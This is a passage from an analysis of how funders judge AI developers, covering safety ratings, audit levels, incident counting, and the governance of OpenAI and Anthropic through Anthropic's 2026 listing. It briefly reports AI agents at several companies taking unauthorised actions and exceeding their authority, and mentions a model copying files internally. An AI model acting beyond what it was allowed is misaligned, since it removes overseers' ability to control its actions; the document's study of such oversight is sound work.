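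A foundation that owns shares, as OpenAI's does, has money at stake in safety decisions. Suppose a foundation owns 25% of a developer, and delaying a risky release would reduce the developer's value by $10 billion. The foundation would lose $2.5 billion that it could have spent on its charitable work, so even trustees who take nothing for themselves have a reason to approve the release. A guardian without shares avoids this conflict, but it needs other funding for its own experts, and it becomes less independent if the developer provides that funding.

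## What ratings, audits and incidents reveal about AI developers

A mission guardian can ask managers for their test records, but most funders have to start with published ratings, outside assessors' findings and news of incidents.

### What the public ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers twice a year. Its summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance. Staff gathered company documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June, and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average across the six areas on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is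 0. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just under 0.9, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only what developers write in their safety frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes 65 criteria, each scored from 0% if the framework doesn't mention it to 100% for exemplary practice. In July 2025 SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said that Google did some good safety research but scored low because its policies contained few firm commitments. A developer can therefore raise its score by adding firm commitments to its framework.

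*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much AI companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each. A company generally earns the point for revealing a practice, good or bad. Twelve of the indicators concern how the company acquired its training data, and only five concern the risks of its model. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that the company is open about its work, but is only weak evidence of how it would handle a dangerous model.

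The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may be due to harder criteria, since 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

### How far the rankings agree

Five American developers appear in all three ratings, and the table ranks them only against each other. The third column uses the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025).

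| Developer | SaferAI, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Wan and colleagues, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Google | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Meta | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A rank correlation summarises how closely two orderings match. It is 1 if they are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* companies whose two ranks differ by *d*, it equals

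1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Among the three 2025 rankings, SaferAI's has a correlation of 0.7 with both the Future of Life Institute's and the transparency index's, which have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. Two random orderings of five companies would correlate at 0.7 or higher about one time in nine, so this apparent agreement may be due to chance.

Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance offer a benchmark with far more data. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. (These are correlations of scores, not ranks, so they are only roughly comparable with the figures for AI.) Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99. Berg and colleagues attribute this closer agreement partly to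 a clear target (the chance that a borrower will default) and partly to mature accounting standards, neither of which AI raters have.

To find out why the agencies disagreed, Berg and colleagues sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories. They traced 56% of the divergence to agencies measuring the same thing differently, 38% to agencies covering different things and 6% to agencies weighting the categories differently. So an investor can't remove much of the disagreement by reweighting the agencies' scores.

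The order at the top of the Future of Life Institute's index also stays the same if a funder who cares mainly about catastrophe drops two of the six areas, current harms and information sharing. Averaging the remaining letter grades gives Anthropic about 2.3, OpenAI 2.0, Google DeepMind 1.75 and Meta 1.1. Lower down, xAI moves from seventh to fifth.

Berg and colleagues' ESG study also found that agencies agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of only 0.30, which matters for anyone assessing an AI developer's charter or board. The study found a halo effect too, in which an agency that rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it higher in the others. This explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Anthropic leads in five of the six areas of the summer 2026 index, which could reflect consistently better practice, a halo effect or both. Outsiders can't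 tell which, because the institute keeps each expert's grades confidential.

The ratings differ most for developers that publish their models for anyone to download. Wan and colleagues found these companies more transparent than average, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. DeepSeek was still in the middle group for transparency, yet it failed the Future of Life Institute's index. Mistral came last in that index and objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That objection has less force against tests of the models themselves. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how models behave when they act on their own as agents. The differences were large, and open models did worst.

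### What outside raters cannot see

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are true. Companies rarely disclose how much they spend on protecting their models from theft, so the institute could not assess this. It also thinks its method may undervalue safety culture. These gaps are serious for the public because a stolen model or a culture of ignoring warnings could lead to the kind of harm a funder would want to avoid. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the institute's scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

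Agreement between the raters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on the same documents. The Future of Life Institute's own experts grade safety frameworks, but they use SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence. A false statement in a developer's published report could therefore raise that developer's marks in all three ratings.

Scores also depend on the effort companies put into disclosure. Companies that prepared their own disclosures did considerably better in the transparency index, but the number willing to do so fell from 14 in 2024 to seven in 2025. xAI skipped the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time in 2026 and fell from fourth place to seventh. Its practices may have deteriorated, or the experts may simply have had less information. The difference doesn't matter much for some decisions, since a procurement body that needs evidence before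 it buys can reasonably treat a lack of disclosure as a reason to look elsewhere.

The five large developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle of the transparency index. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. If so, the index encourages companies to aim for an average score, and funders learn little from it about which of them would do more than they have to.

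A funder can learn more from the index by reading the reviewers' recommendations than by comparing totals. The gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, is smaller than the step between a C and a C+. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the approval of top executives. They found Meta's whistleblowing policies reasonable but undermined by the company's enforcement of an agreement that bars criticism. An investor can ask about each of these specific points before signing.

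Gathering this material has become easier. Wan and colleagues built an AI search agent to help study six companies that had not submitted reports. For the average company, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators, but on eight it missed information that people had found. Experts still had to check everything because the agent also returned irrelevant material. Even a small foundation could use such a tool to read what developers publish, but it can't find information they keep private.

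### What an audit could add

An assessor needs access to a company's unpublished records to learn more than a public rating can show. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that cover misuse of models, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. Depending on the level of assurance, auditors might interview staff and examine a model's internal workings, training records, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of decisions. A developer could protect its secrets by showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises.

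The table applies their four levels of assurance to the earlier example in which Alder secretly shortened its tests.

| Level | What auditors rely on | What Alder could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the best current practice | Mostly information from the company, about a particular system | The shorter tests, if its summary leaves them out |
| 2: a near-term goal for the leading developers | More confidential information, fewer company statements, a view of the whole company | The shorter tests, if managers alter the records |
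| 3: not yet feasible | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across all relevant systems and processes | A deception that many staff help to maintain |
| 4: not yet feasible | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Nothing important that it knows about |

The examples in the last column are mine, and Brundage and colleagues define the levels in more general terms. Moving from the first level to the second would help a great deal in Alder's case, because records of computing power would show machines being moved away from the safety team. It would also make lying riskier, since managers would have to falsify several kinds of record and hope that no colleague told the auditors.

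Even a perfect audit at the fourth level could miss a danger that Alder's own staff hadn't recognised. A developer may also lack information about its customers, and access to its files can't reveal what it never recorded. According to the Future of Life Institute, when reporters asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike, he conceded that he didn't know how the system had been used.

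Brundage and colleagues want investors, philanthropists, insurers and AI companies to pay for independent checks on auditors. They also want governments to set up a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The repeat readings in the Gujarat trial were a similar check on auditors. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which might benefit from greater demand for audits. But their proposal would also expose bad auditors, so it isn't purely self-interested.

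### Audit laws and promises of access

American states have begun to pass laws on AI developers' safety practices. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers the relevant provisions of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as reference points, describing the laws as in force or due to take effect. Obeying such laws reveals little about a developer's motives, but the public benefits if the required practices work and somebody enforces them.

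The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, with certification giving developers a defence in some lawsuits. Another California bill, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors, with a way to report misconduct. A register helps funders find auditors and avoid bad ones, but it doesn't make developers hire them. The legal defence in SB 813 would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but careless developers would look for the most lenient certifier unless the state stopped them from choosing their own.

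Other commitments concern access. The White House accord of September 2026 has a provision on auditors, and developers have pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator inside the company could notice a shortened test while it was happening, whereas a visiting auditor might arrive after the release. The evaluator might also come to depend on the developer's goodwill, especially if the developer pays evaluators and decides which ones stay.

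A funder should look at the terms on which an evaluator works. An evaluator gives a funder real information if managers can't dismiss it and it can see internal models and publish without permission, but one that works under a confidentiality agreement and reports only to management mainly helps the managers. A careless developer can pledge access with little consequence until an evaluator has started work and can report what it finds. A government customer can get a firmer commitment by writing testing rights into a contract.

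### Failures, pauses and changed pledges in 2026

Funders can compare the ratings with the events of 2026. Agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took unauthorised actions. OpenAI paused some training in August and later shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The Future of Life Institute also records a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots, including OpenAI's and Google's, encouraged self-harm in people who then died by suicide. Courts have not yet decided many of these claims, so a lawsuit is weaker evidence than an established failure.

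The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached a danger threshold. Some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. Anthropic removed its pledge in February. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

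Making a pause conditional can be reasonable, because the public may end up less safe if a careful developer stops and a careless one carries on. But a condition can also make a promise almost empty. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these positions would apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped at once on the same verifiable terms. None of the three defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

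OpenAI then paused some training without waiting for such an agreement. A funder that had read only its policies would have expected it to wait. Managers can break a promise under pressure, or do more than they promised when a danger becomes obvious or bad publicity becomes damaging. A pause is evidence that a developer can stop, but also that a problem made stopping necessary. To judge which matters more, a funder would need to know who raised the alarm, how long managers took to act and what they changed before restarting.

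### Whether the ratings predicted any of it

The December 2025 index came out before these events, so its grades can be checked against them. Of the eight companies it covered, the four whose agents acted without authorisation in 2026 ranked first, second, third and sixth. Four companies picked at random would include all of the top three only about 7% of the time. Taken at face value, this means that companies with higher grades were more likely to have an incident.

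That conclusion is probably wrong, because the top three differ from the others in more than safety. They build some of the most capable agents, disclose more, and have many customers, researchers and journalists watching them. A laboratory with few users could have worse safeguards and no known incidents. The test is therefore too crude to show that the ratings were wrong, but it gives a funder no reason to think the ratings can predict which developer will have the next failure.

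The four companies that the Future of Life Institute names for changing their pledges had at least made them, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published a full safety framework. If every developer that made a pledge weakened it, no ranking could have shown which ones would keep theirs. But the December index ranked Anthropic first in every area, and the company dropped its pledge about two months later. Funders who took the top grade as a sign that Anthropic's commitments would last were mistaken.

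Falling SaferAI scores may have given early warning for at most two of four developers that weakened their pledges. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in July 2025 than in October 2024, and both later weakened their pledges. OpenAI and Meta also weakened theirs, although their scores had not fallen.

The ratings did better as a judgement on the whole industry. Fortune (2025) reported that every company in the December index received Ds and Fs for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling very powerful systems, and that reviewers found the lack of planning "jarring". The following year, agents exceeded their authority at four companies, which is consistent with that verdict. A warning that applies to every developer doesn't help an investor choose between them. It is more useful to a government deciding whether to regulate them all, or to a foundation deciding whether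 to fund research on control.

Anthropic, the leader, received nearly the same rating afterwards, a C+ in July 2026, although reviewers asked it to reverse the change and complained that such retreats had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A broken promise can have little effect on a rating that averages six areas. A funder that cares about reliability should keep its own list of each developer's commitments, with the date and reason for every change.

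### Why a long list of incidents is hard to interpret

Suppose a developer called Alder has ten serious incidents in a year, detects eight and publishes all eight. Another, Birch, has 40, detects 16 and publishes four. A funder that counted published incidents would think Birch was twice as safe as Alder, although Birch had four times as many incidents. Punishing developers for every published incident would also discourage openness, just as hostile coverage of test results may.

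Incidents that outsiders discover can help to correct the count. Suppose victims and researchers independently find half of each company's incidents. At Alder they find five, of which it had already published four. At Birch they find 20, of which it had already published two. If the developer's list and the outsiders' list are independent, the total is roughly

(incidents the developer published × incidents outsiders found) / incidents on both lists.

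This gives 8 × 5 / 4 = 10 for Alder and 4 × 20 / 2 = 40 for Birch. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The share of outsiders' findings that each developer had already published also gives an estimate of its openness, which is 80% for Alder and 10% for Birch.

The lists won't be fully independent. Dramatic failures are more likely to appear on both, so the formula will tend to underestimate the total. A developer might also publish an incident only after learning that a journalist has the story, and the funder should leave such disclosures out of the overlap. With only a few incidents per company, the estimate would be very rough. It would also leave out incidents that outsiders have no chance of seeing, such as a model copying files inside the company.

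Funders also need to adjust incident counts for use. If Alder's agents had ten incidents in a million tasks and Birch's had four in 200,000, Birch's rate would be twice as high, at 20 per million tasks. Severity matters too. One attack on an outside organisation may deserve more weight than 50 cases in which an agent deleted the wrong file, especially for a funder that counts harm to the public. An investor that counts only its own losses might care more about whichever incident made the news.

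### How the indicators compare

Funders learn the most by combining evidence with different weaknesses. For example, a company can quickly rewrite a policy but has less control over whether outsiders find failures. The ratings of cost and independence below are my own judgements, based on the evidence above.

| Indicator | Cost to fake | Independence | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policy | Very low, since a developer can copy one and change it later | None | Stated intentions |
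| Score for a written framework (SaferAI) | Low, because more promises raise the score | The scorers are independent, but the developer writes the text | Planned handling of risks |
| Transparency score | Fairly low, though it takes staff time | Independent scorers, mostly using the developer's facts | Disclosure, much of it unrelated to severe risks |
| Expert grades (Future of Life Institute) | Moderate, because reviewers also use press reports and outside tests | Independent experts, with many facts from the developer | A broad range of practices, but little on security or culture |
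| Outside tests of released models | Moderate, because a developer can train a model for known tests | High if the testers need no favours from the developer | Behaviour of public models under test conditions |
| Level 1 audit | Moderate, because the developer supplies most of the information | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | Mainly a particular system |
| Level 2 audit | High, because several kinds of record must agree | Depends on who chooses and pays the auditor | The company as a whole, including internal use |
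| Embedded evaluator | High if the evaluator has free access, low if managers control it | Depends on who can dismiss the evaluator and approve publication | Day-to-day decisions as they happen |
| Incidents the developer reports | Very low, because it can stay silent | None | Failures it noticed and chose to reveal |
| Incidents outsiders find | High | High | Failures with visible effects outside the company |
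| Paused training or a shelved release | High if it costs revenue, low if the product wasn't ready | Outsiders may see that a release stopped but not why | Willingness to stop on one occasion |

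## How investors have chosen among AI developers

Investors were choosing among AI developers years before anyone published safety ratings. OpenAI and Anthropic are the most revealing cases, because both promised to put a mission above profit and then raised money from people who wanted a return. Their funders' rights ranged from a board seat to shares with no vote.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

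OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, awarded it $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. He and his colleagues expected the partnership to matter more than the money, because a director could influence how OpenAI approached safety.

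Open Philanthropy knew OpenAI unusually well. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy on AI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. A funder can learn more from such ties than from any document about a developer's qualities that are hard to observe, but they also make it harder to judge the developer impartially.

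The board seat gave Open Philanthropy information and a vote, but the grant came with no shares, so its influence depended on who sat on the board. Karnofsky left in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the same year. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved without the grant. If other donors would have given the same sum, Open Philanthropy gained influence without increasing OpenAI's funding.

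### A cap on investors' profits

In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money while the non-profit stayed in control. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The investors could not vote on board members, and OpenAI told them that its mission came before their returns.

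A cap on returns affects what investors want only when returns might exceed it. Suppose a cautious plan would certainly return 80 times the investment, while a riskier one has a 40% chance of returning 300 times and otherwise returns nothing. Without a cap, the risky plan is worth 120 times the investment on average, so investors prefer it. With a cap of 100 times, it is worth only 40, so they prefer the cautious plan. But if the cautious plan returned 20 times the investment and the risky one had a 40% chance of returning 75 times, the risky plan would be worth 30 on average, and investors would prefer it with or without the cap. Investors who did not expect returns to exceed the cap therefore had as much reason to want speed as the owners of any other startup.

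### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's non-profit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and said it had lost confidence in him. OpenAI was worth more than $80 billion at the time, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Five days later, under pressure from staff, Microsoft and venture investors, the board reinstated Altman. Only one of the four directors who had dismissed him stayed on the board.

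None of the people who forced this reversal had a vote on the board. The employees could leave, and Microsoft could hire them. Many employees also owned shares that would have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman but no way to keep the staff, and a developer without its staff is worth very little. A funder that relies on a mission guardian therefore has to ask how many employees would stay if the guardian used its powers.

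Over the next few days, investors and customers of Anthropic asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. Time reports that he told all of them it could not. They were asking about a risk to their money. A funder who wanted the board to be able to stop a dangerous project might find his answer worrying.

### OpenAI's 2025 recapitalisation

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and gave investors ordinary shares with no cap on profits. To do this, it needed an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise the non-profit. Fried and Reiter (2026) examine the new structure in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the shares and could appoint and remove every director. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares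 could remove a third of the directors within 12 months.

On safety and security matters, the new charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not profit, and lets a committee of the Foundation veto the company's actions. Fried and Reiter think this veto could apply to many kinds of decisions, because so many AI projects raise safety issues. But when they wrote, every director of the company also sat on the Foundation's board, so the veto mostly gave the same people a second chance to block a decision.

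Investors can still put pressure on this arrangement by paying less for the shares. Fried told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to go public at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change the agreement. Such a change would help investors but remove a protection that the attorneys general had negotiated for the public.

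### Anthropic's early backers and its suppliers

Dario and Daniela Amodei and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on catastrophic risks for years, led its first funding round of $124 million. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder professed similar concerns, then invested about $500 million. FTX collapsed in 2022, its founder went to prison for fraud, and its administrators sold the Anthropic shares in 2024 to repay creditors. The buyers did not have to share FTX's stated aims. Developers can misjudge funders just as funders can misjudge developers, and even a well-intentioned funder cannot control how its shares are used after they are sold.

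Suppliers soon replaced idealists as the main source of money. By mid-2024, Anthropic had raised $7 billion in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google. These suppliers have almost no votes, so they influence Anthropic mainly through their contracts. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services, $110 billion on Amazon's and $31 billion on Microsoft's, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 48% of its revenue comes through marketplaces run by these and other partners, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

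Anthropic would still owe those bills on schedule if it delayed a release. If it spread the $252 billion evenly over seven to ten years, it would owe these three suppliers between $25 billion and $36 billion a year. It held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, enough to cover at least three and a half years of such payments without any revenue, though its other computing commitments would shorten that considerably. So Anthropic can afford a delay of several months, but its contracts give its managers a strong reason to keep any delay short.

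### Who controls Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company. The trust could at first elect one of five directors. Its share of the board grew as Anthropic raised money, and under the October 2026 prospectus it elects four of seven.

That majority may give the trust less control than it seems to. In April 2026 one of the trust's four appointees was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, according to Fried and Reiter. If she sided with her fellow managers in a dispute, the other three would be in the minority. The trust also cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit notes, and would have to appoint directors willing to do so. Fried and Reiter add that the trust was entitled to only five days' notice of certain major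 transactions, and it would not learn from such a notice that managers had shortened a safety test.

The founders decide most other matters that go to a shareholder vote, including shareholder proposals and the election of the remaining directors. Their company, Founder LLC, owns the single share with 50.1% of the votes. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use that share, so any four can decide the outcome, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

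The founders also have a lot of their own money at stake. According to figures from the revised prospectus in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each owns between 241 million and 246 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. A 10% fall in the price would cost each of them about $2 billion, including about $400 million on the 20% of their equity that they haven't pledged to charity. They therefore have good reason to protect shareholders' money, though that isn't the same as protecting the public.

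Founder control ends only if fewer than three of Anthropic's seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition then begins, after which the special share disappears. Unlike the sunset clause that Cremers and colleagues suggest, this rule sets no time limit, so it does not address founders who stay too long. After the transition, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). This would slow a hostile takeover, because an outsider could replace only about a third of the board at one annual meeting.

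The two companies have given their guardians quite different powers.

| | OpenAI after October 2025 | Anthropic after its listing |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Guardian's financial stake | 26% at the time of Fried and Reiter's paper | None |
| Directors it elects | All | Four of seven |
| Veto on safety grounds | Yes, through a committee | No |
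| What directors weigh on safety matters | Only the mission | The mission, stockholders and other people affected |

On paper, OpenAI's guardian is much stronger. But OpenAI's board also had strong powers in 2023, and they proved hard to use.

### Ben & Jerry's risk

Fried and Reiter think investors should be wary of guardians like these. They know of only one earlier company, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where self-appointed guardians could override investors in favour of a mission that sharply conflicted with profit. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could protect the brand's social mission. The directors and Unilever settled their disputes in private for two decades.

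In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that the company would not renew its agreement with its Israeli licensee, because they thought the licensee's sales conflicted with the company's social mission. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, and lawsuits followed. Unilever lost billions of dollars of market value during the dispute, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

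Fried and Reiter define "Ben & Jerry's risk" as the risk that guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They count OpenAI in 2023 as the second case. Sam Altman's dismissal nearly wiped out investors, and most of the directors lost their seats. Safety-minded researchers later left to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI. In their view, the underlying problem is that guardians answer to nobody. A company can pay managers based on profits, but it has no measure of benefit to humanity for rewarding guardians.

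Two cases are too few to show how large the risk is. Ben & Jerry's went 21 years before its public failure, and OpenAI went almost five after it first took investors' money. That makes two failures in about 26 company-years, or roughly 8% a year. Even if the yearly risk is constant and the same at both companies, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to more than 20%. The OpenAI case is also disputable, because some of the researchers might have left anyway. Fried also discloses that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

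Their paper is more convincing when it explains why the Danish foundations offer little reassurance. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for medical research and other causes with money from the drugmaker it controls, so higher profits serve its mission. OpenAI's mission, by contrast, could require it to abandon a profitable project. The long absence of conflict between foundations and investors in Denmark is therefore weak evidence of what would happen at a company where the two want different things.

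Most of this analysis concerns investors. Fried and Reiter say they do not know whether society is better off with guardians whom investors cannot remove. They also doubt that guardians at one or two developers would do the public much good, because rivals without guardians would take up any projects those developers abandoned.

### Who can remove Anthropic's guardians

Before the listing, Anthropic's investors had a protection that OpenAI's investors lack. A supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent, and so could presumably dismiss the trustees. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch". Anthropic had not disclosed the size of the required supermajority, although the trust's legal advisers wrote that it would grow over time. The founders together held about 13% of the equity, enough to block a change that required 90% approval but not one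 that required 80%.

Fried and Reiter expect the threat of dismissal to discourage unreasonable behaviour by directors whom the trust appoints. They doubt that investors would use the switch if humanity were really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism or government action. This view is optimistic, because guardians usually have to act while the danger is still uncertain, and investors who stand to lose billions from a delay can easily persuade themselves that the delay is unreasonable.

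The listing has changed who holds this kind of power. After a close reading of the registration statement, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors cannot win a general vote alone, because all the ordinary shares together carry only 49.9% of the votes. It is unclear whether they kept another way to overrule the trust, such as a vote that excludes the founders' special share. If Mowshowitz is right and they did not, that power has passed from investors to insiders. Fried and Reiter's May 2026 judgement that Anthropic carries much less Ben & Jerry's risk than OpenAI would then need revising.

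The change benefits the public because investors can no longer remove trustees for being too careful. The drawback is that several of the people who could overrule the trust are company managers, whom the trust is supposed to restrain.

### Amoral drift

Other scholars think the greater danger is that guardians will do too little. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that companies with a social mission tend to drift towards profit, perhaps inevitably. It attributes much of this drift to employees who own shares, whom it calls "superstakeholders". Fried and Reiter list other sources of pressure that scholars have identified, including investors who pay in stages, strategic partners and founders who are too valuable to lose.

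Altman's return fits this theory at least as well as it fits Fried and Reiter's. They think the board went too far, while the note's argument suggests that the profit motive overcame it. Both theories explain the same five days, so the episode cannot show which is right, but they lead to different remedies. Making guardians easier to remove protects investors from a reckless board, but it also makes drift more likely.

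OpenAI's later history mostly supports the drift theory. The company removed its cap on profits, although the attorneys general secured a rule that safety comes first. Anthropic's record is more mixed. It dropped its pledge to pause, but it gave up government revenue to keep limits on how the Pentagon could use its models.

Anthropic's employees have their own class of shares, which carry votes only on special matters. thezvi explains that each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many ordinary shares that employee has pledged to charity. This is one possible way to weaken the pressure towards profit, since people who have given away most of their wealth have less to gain personally from a rushed release. It doesn't remove that pressure, because they may still want a high share price for the sake of their charities, just as a foundation does.

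### What the November offering shows

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion. Trading opened at $111.50, 34% higher. At that price, the same shares would have raised about $28 billion more. With so much demand, a single investor who stayed away for safety reasons would have made almost no difference to how much Anthropic raised.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of their shares. It also warned that the damages from a catastrophic AI incident could be too large to insure. But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and International Business Times counts about 94 pages of risks in this prospectus. Birch could print the same warnings, so investors can learn little from them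 about how much profit a developer would give up.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, to sound like a normal business. By his account, it also made clear that it would not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too, so anyone who bought shares hoping it would slow down alone had reason to expect otherwise.

The high price does not show that investors are confident in Anthropic's safety, because they would also pay a high price if they had never looked into safety, or had looked and did not care. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which is enough to explain a lot of investors' enthusiasm.

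Even if investors did care about safety, the effect on share prices would be hard to detect. In the earlier example, two developers had yearly chances of catastrophe of 2% and 0.2%. The careless developer has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the careful one has a 98% chance. If a catastrophe would make the shares worthless, investors who could tell the two developers apart might pay about 20% more for the careful one. Anthropic's shares rose by more than that between the sale and the first trade, when buyers can hardly have learned anything new about its safety.

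The risk of the worst outcomes may not affect share prices. As Mowshowitz points out, an investor's bonds would be as worthless as their shares if AI killed everyone, so that possibility gives nobody a financial reason to prefer bonds.

Most buyers also had little reason to investigate. If a proper study of a developer's safety cost $5 million and improved an investor's expected return by 1% of its stake, the study would pay for itself only if the stake were above $500 million. Investors with smaller stakes do better to assume that somebody else has checked, and index funds buy whatever is in the index.

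The successful sale also doesn't prove that investors were indifferent to the mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested beforehand that public benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Press estimates of Anthropic's value before the offering ranged from $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, so a 10% discount would have been impossible to detect. Researchers could learn more by comparing how Anthropic's shares and its rivals' shares move on days when Anthropic delays a release or changes a safety policy. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret, because investors also learn from a safety delay that something has gone wrong.

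### Shareholders who ask about safety

Investors who already own shares can ask questions or propose resolutions for other shareholders to vote on. Meta shows the value and limits of this. The company spent years resisting shareholder activists who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the subject. The activists could embarrass Mark Zuckerberg but couldn't outvote him, because he controls most of Meta's votes.

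The activists had identified a risk that later cost every shareholder a lot of money. But people could see that harm and sue over it. A shareholder who proposes better protection against a rare catastrophe cannot point to comparable losses.

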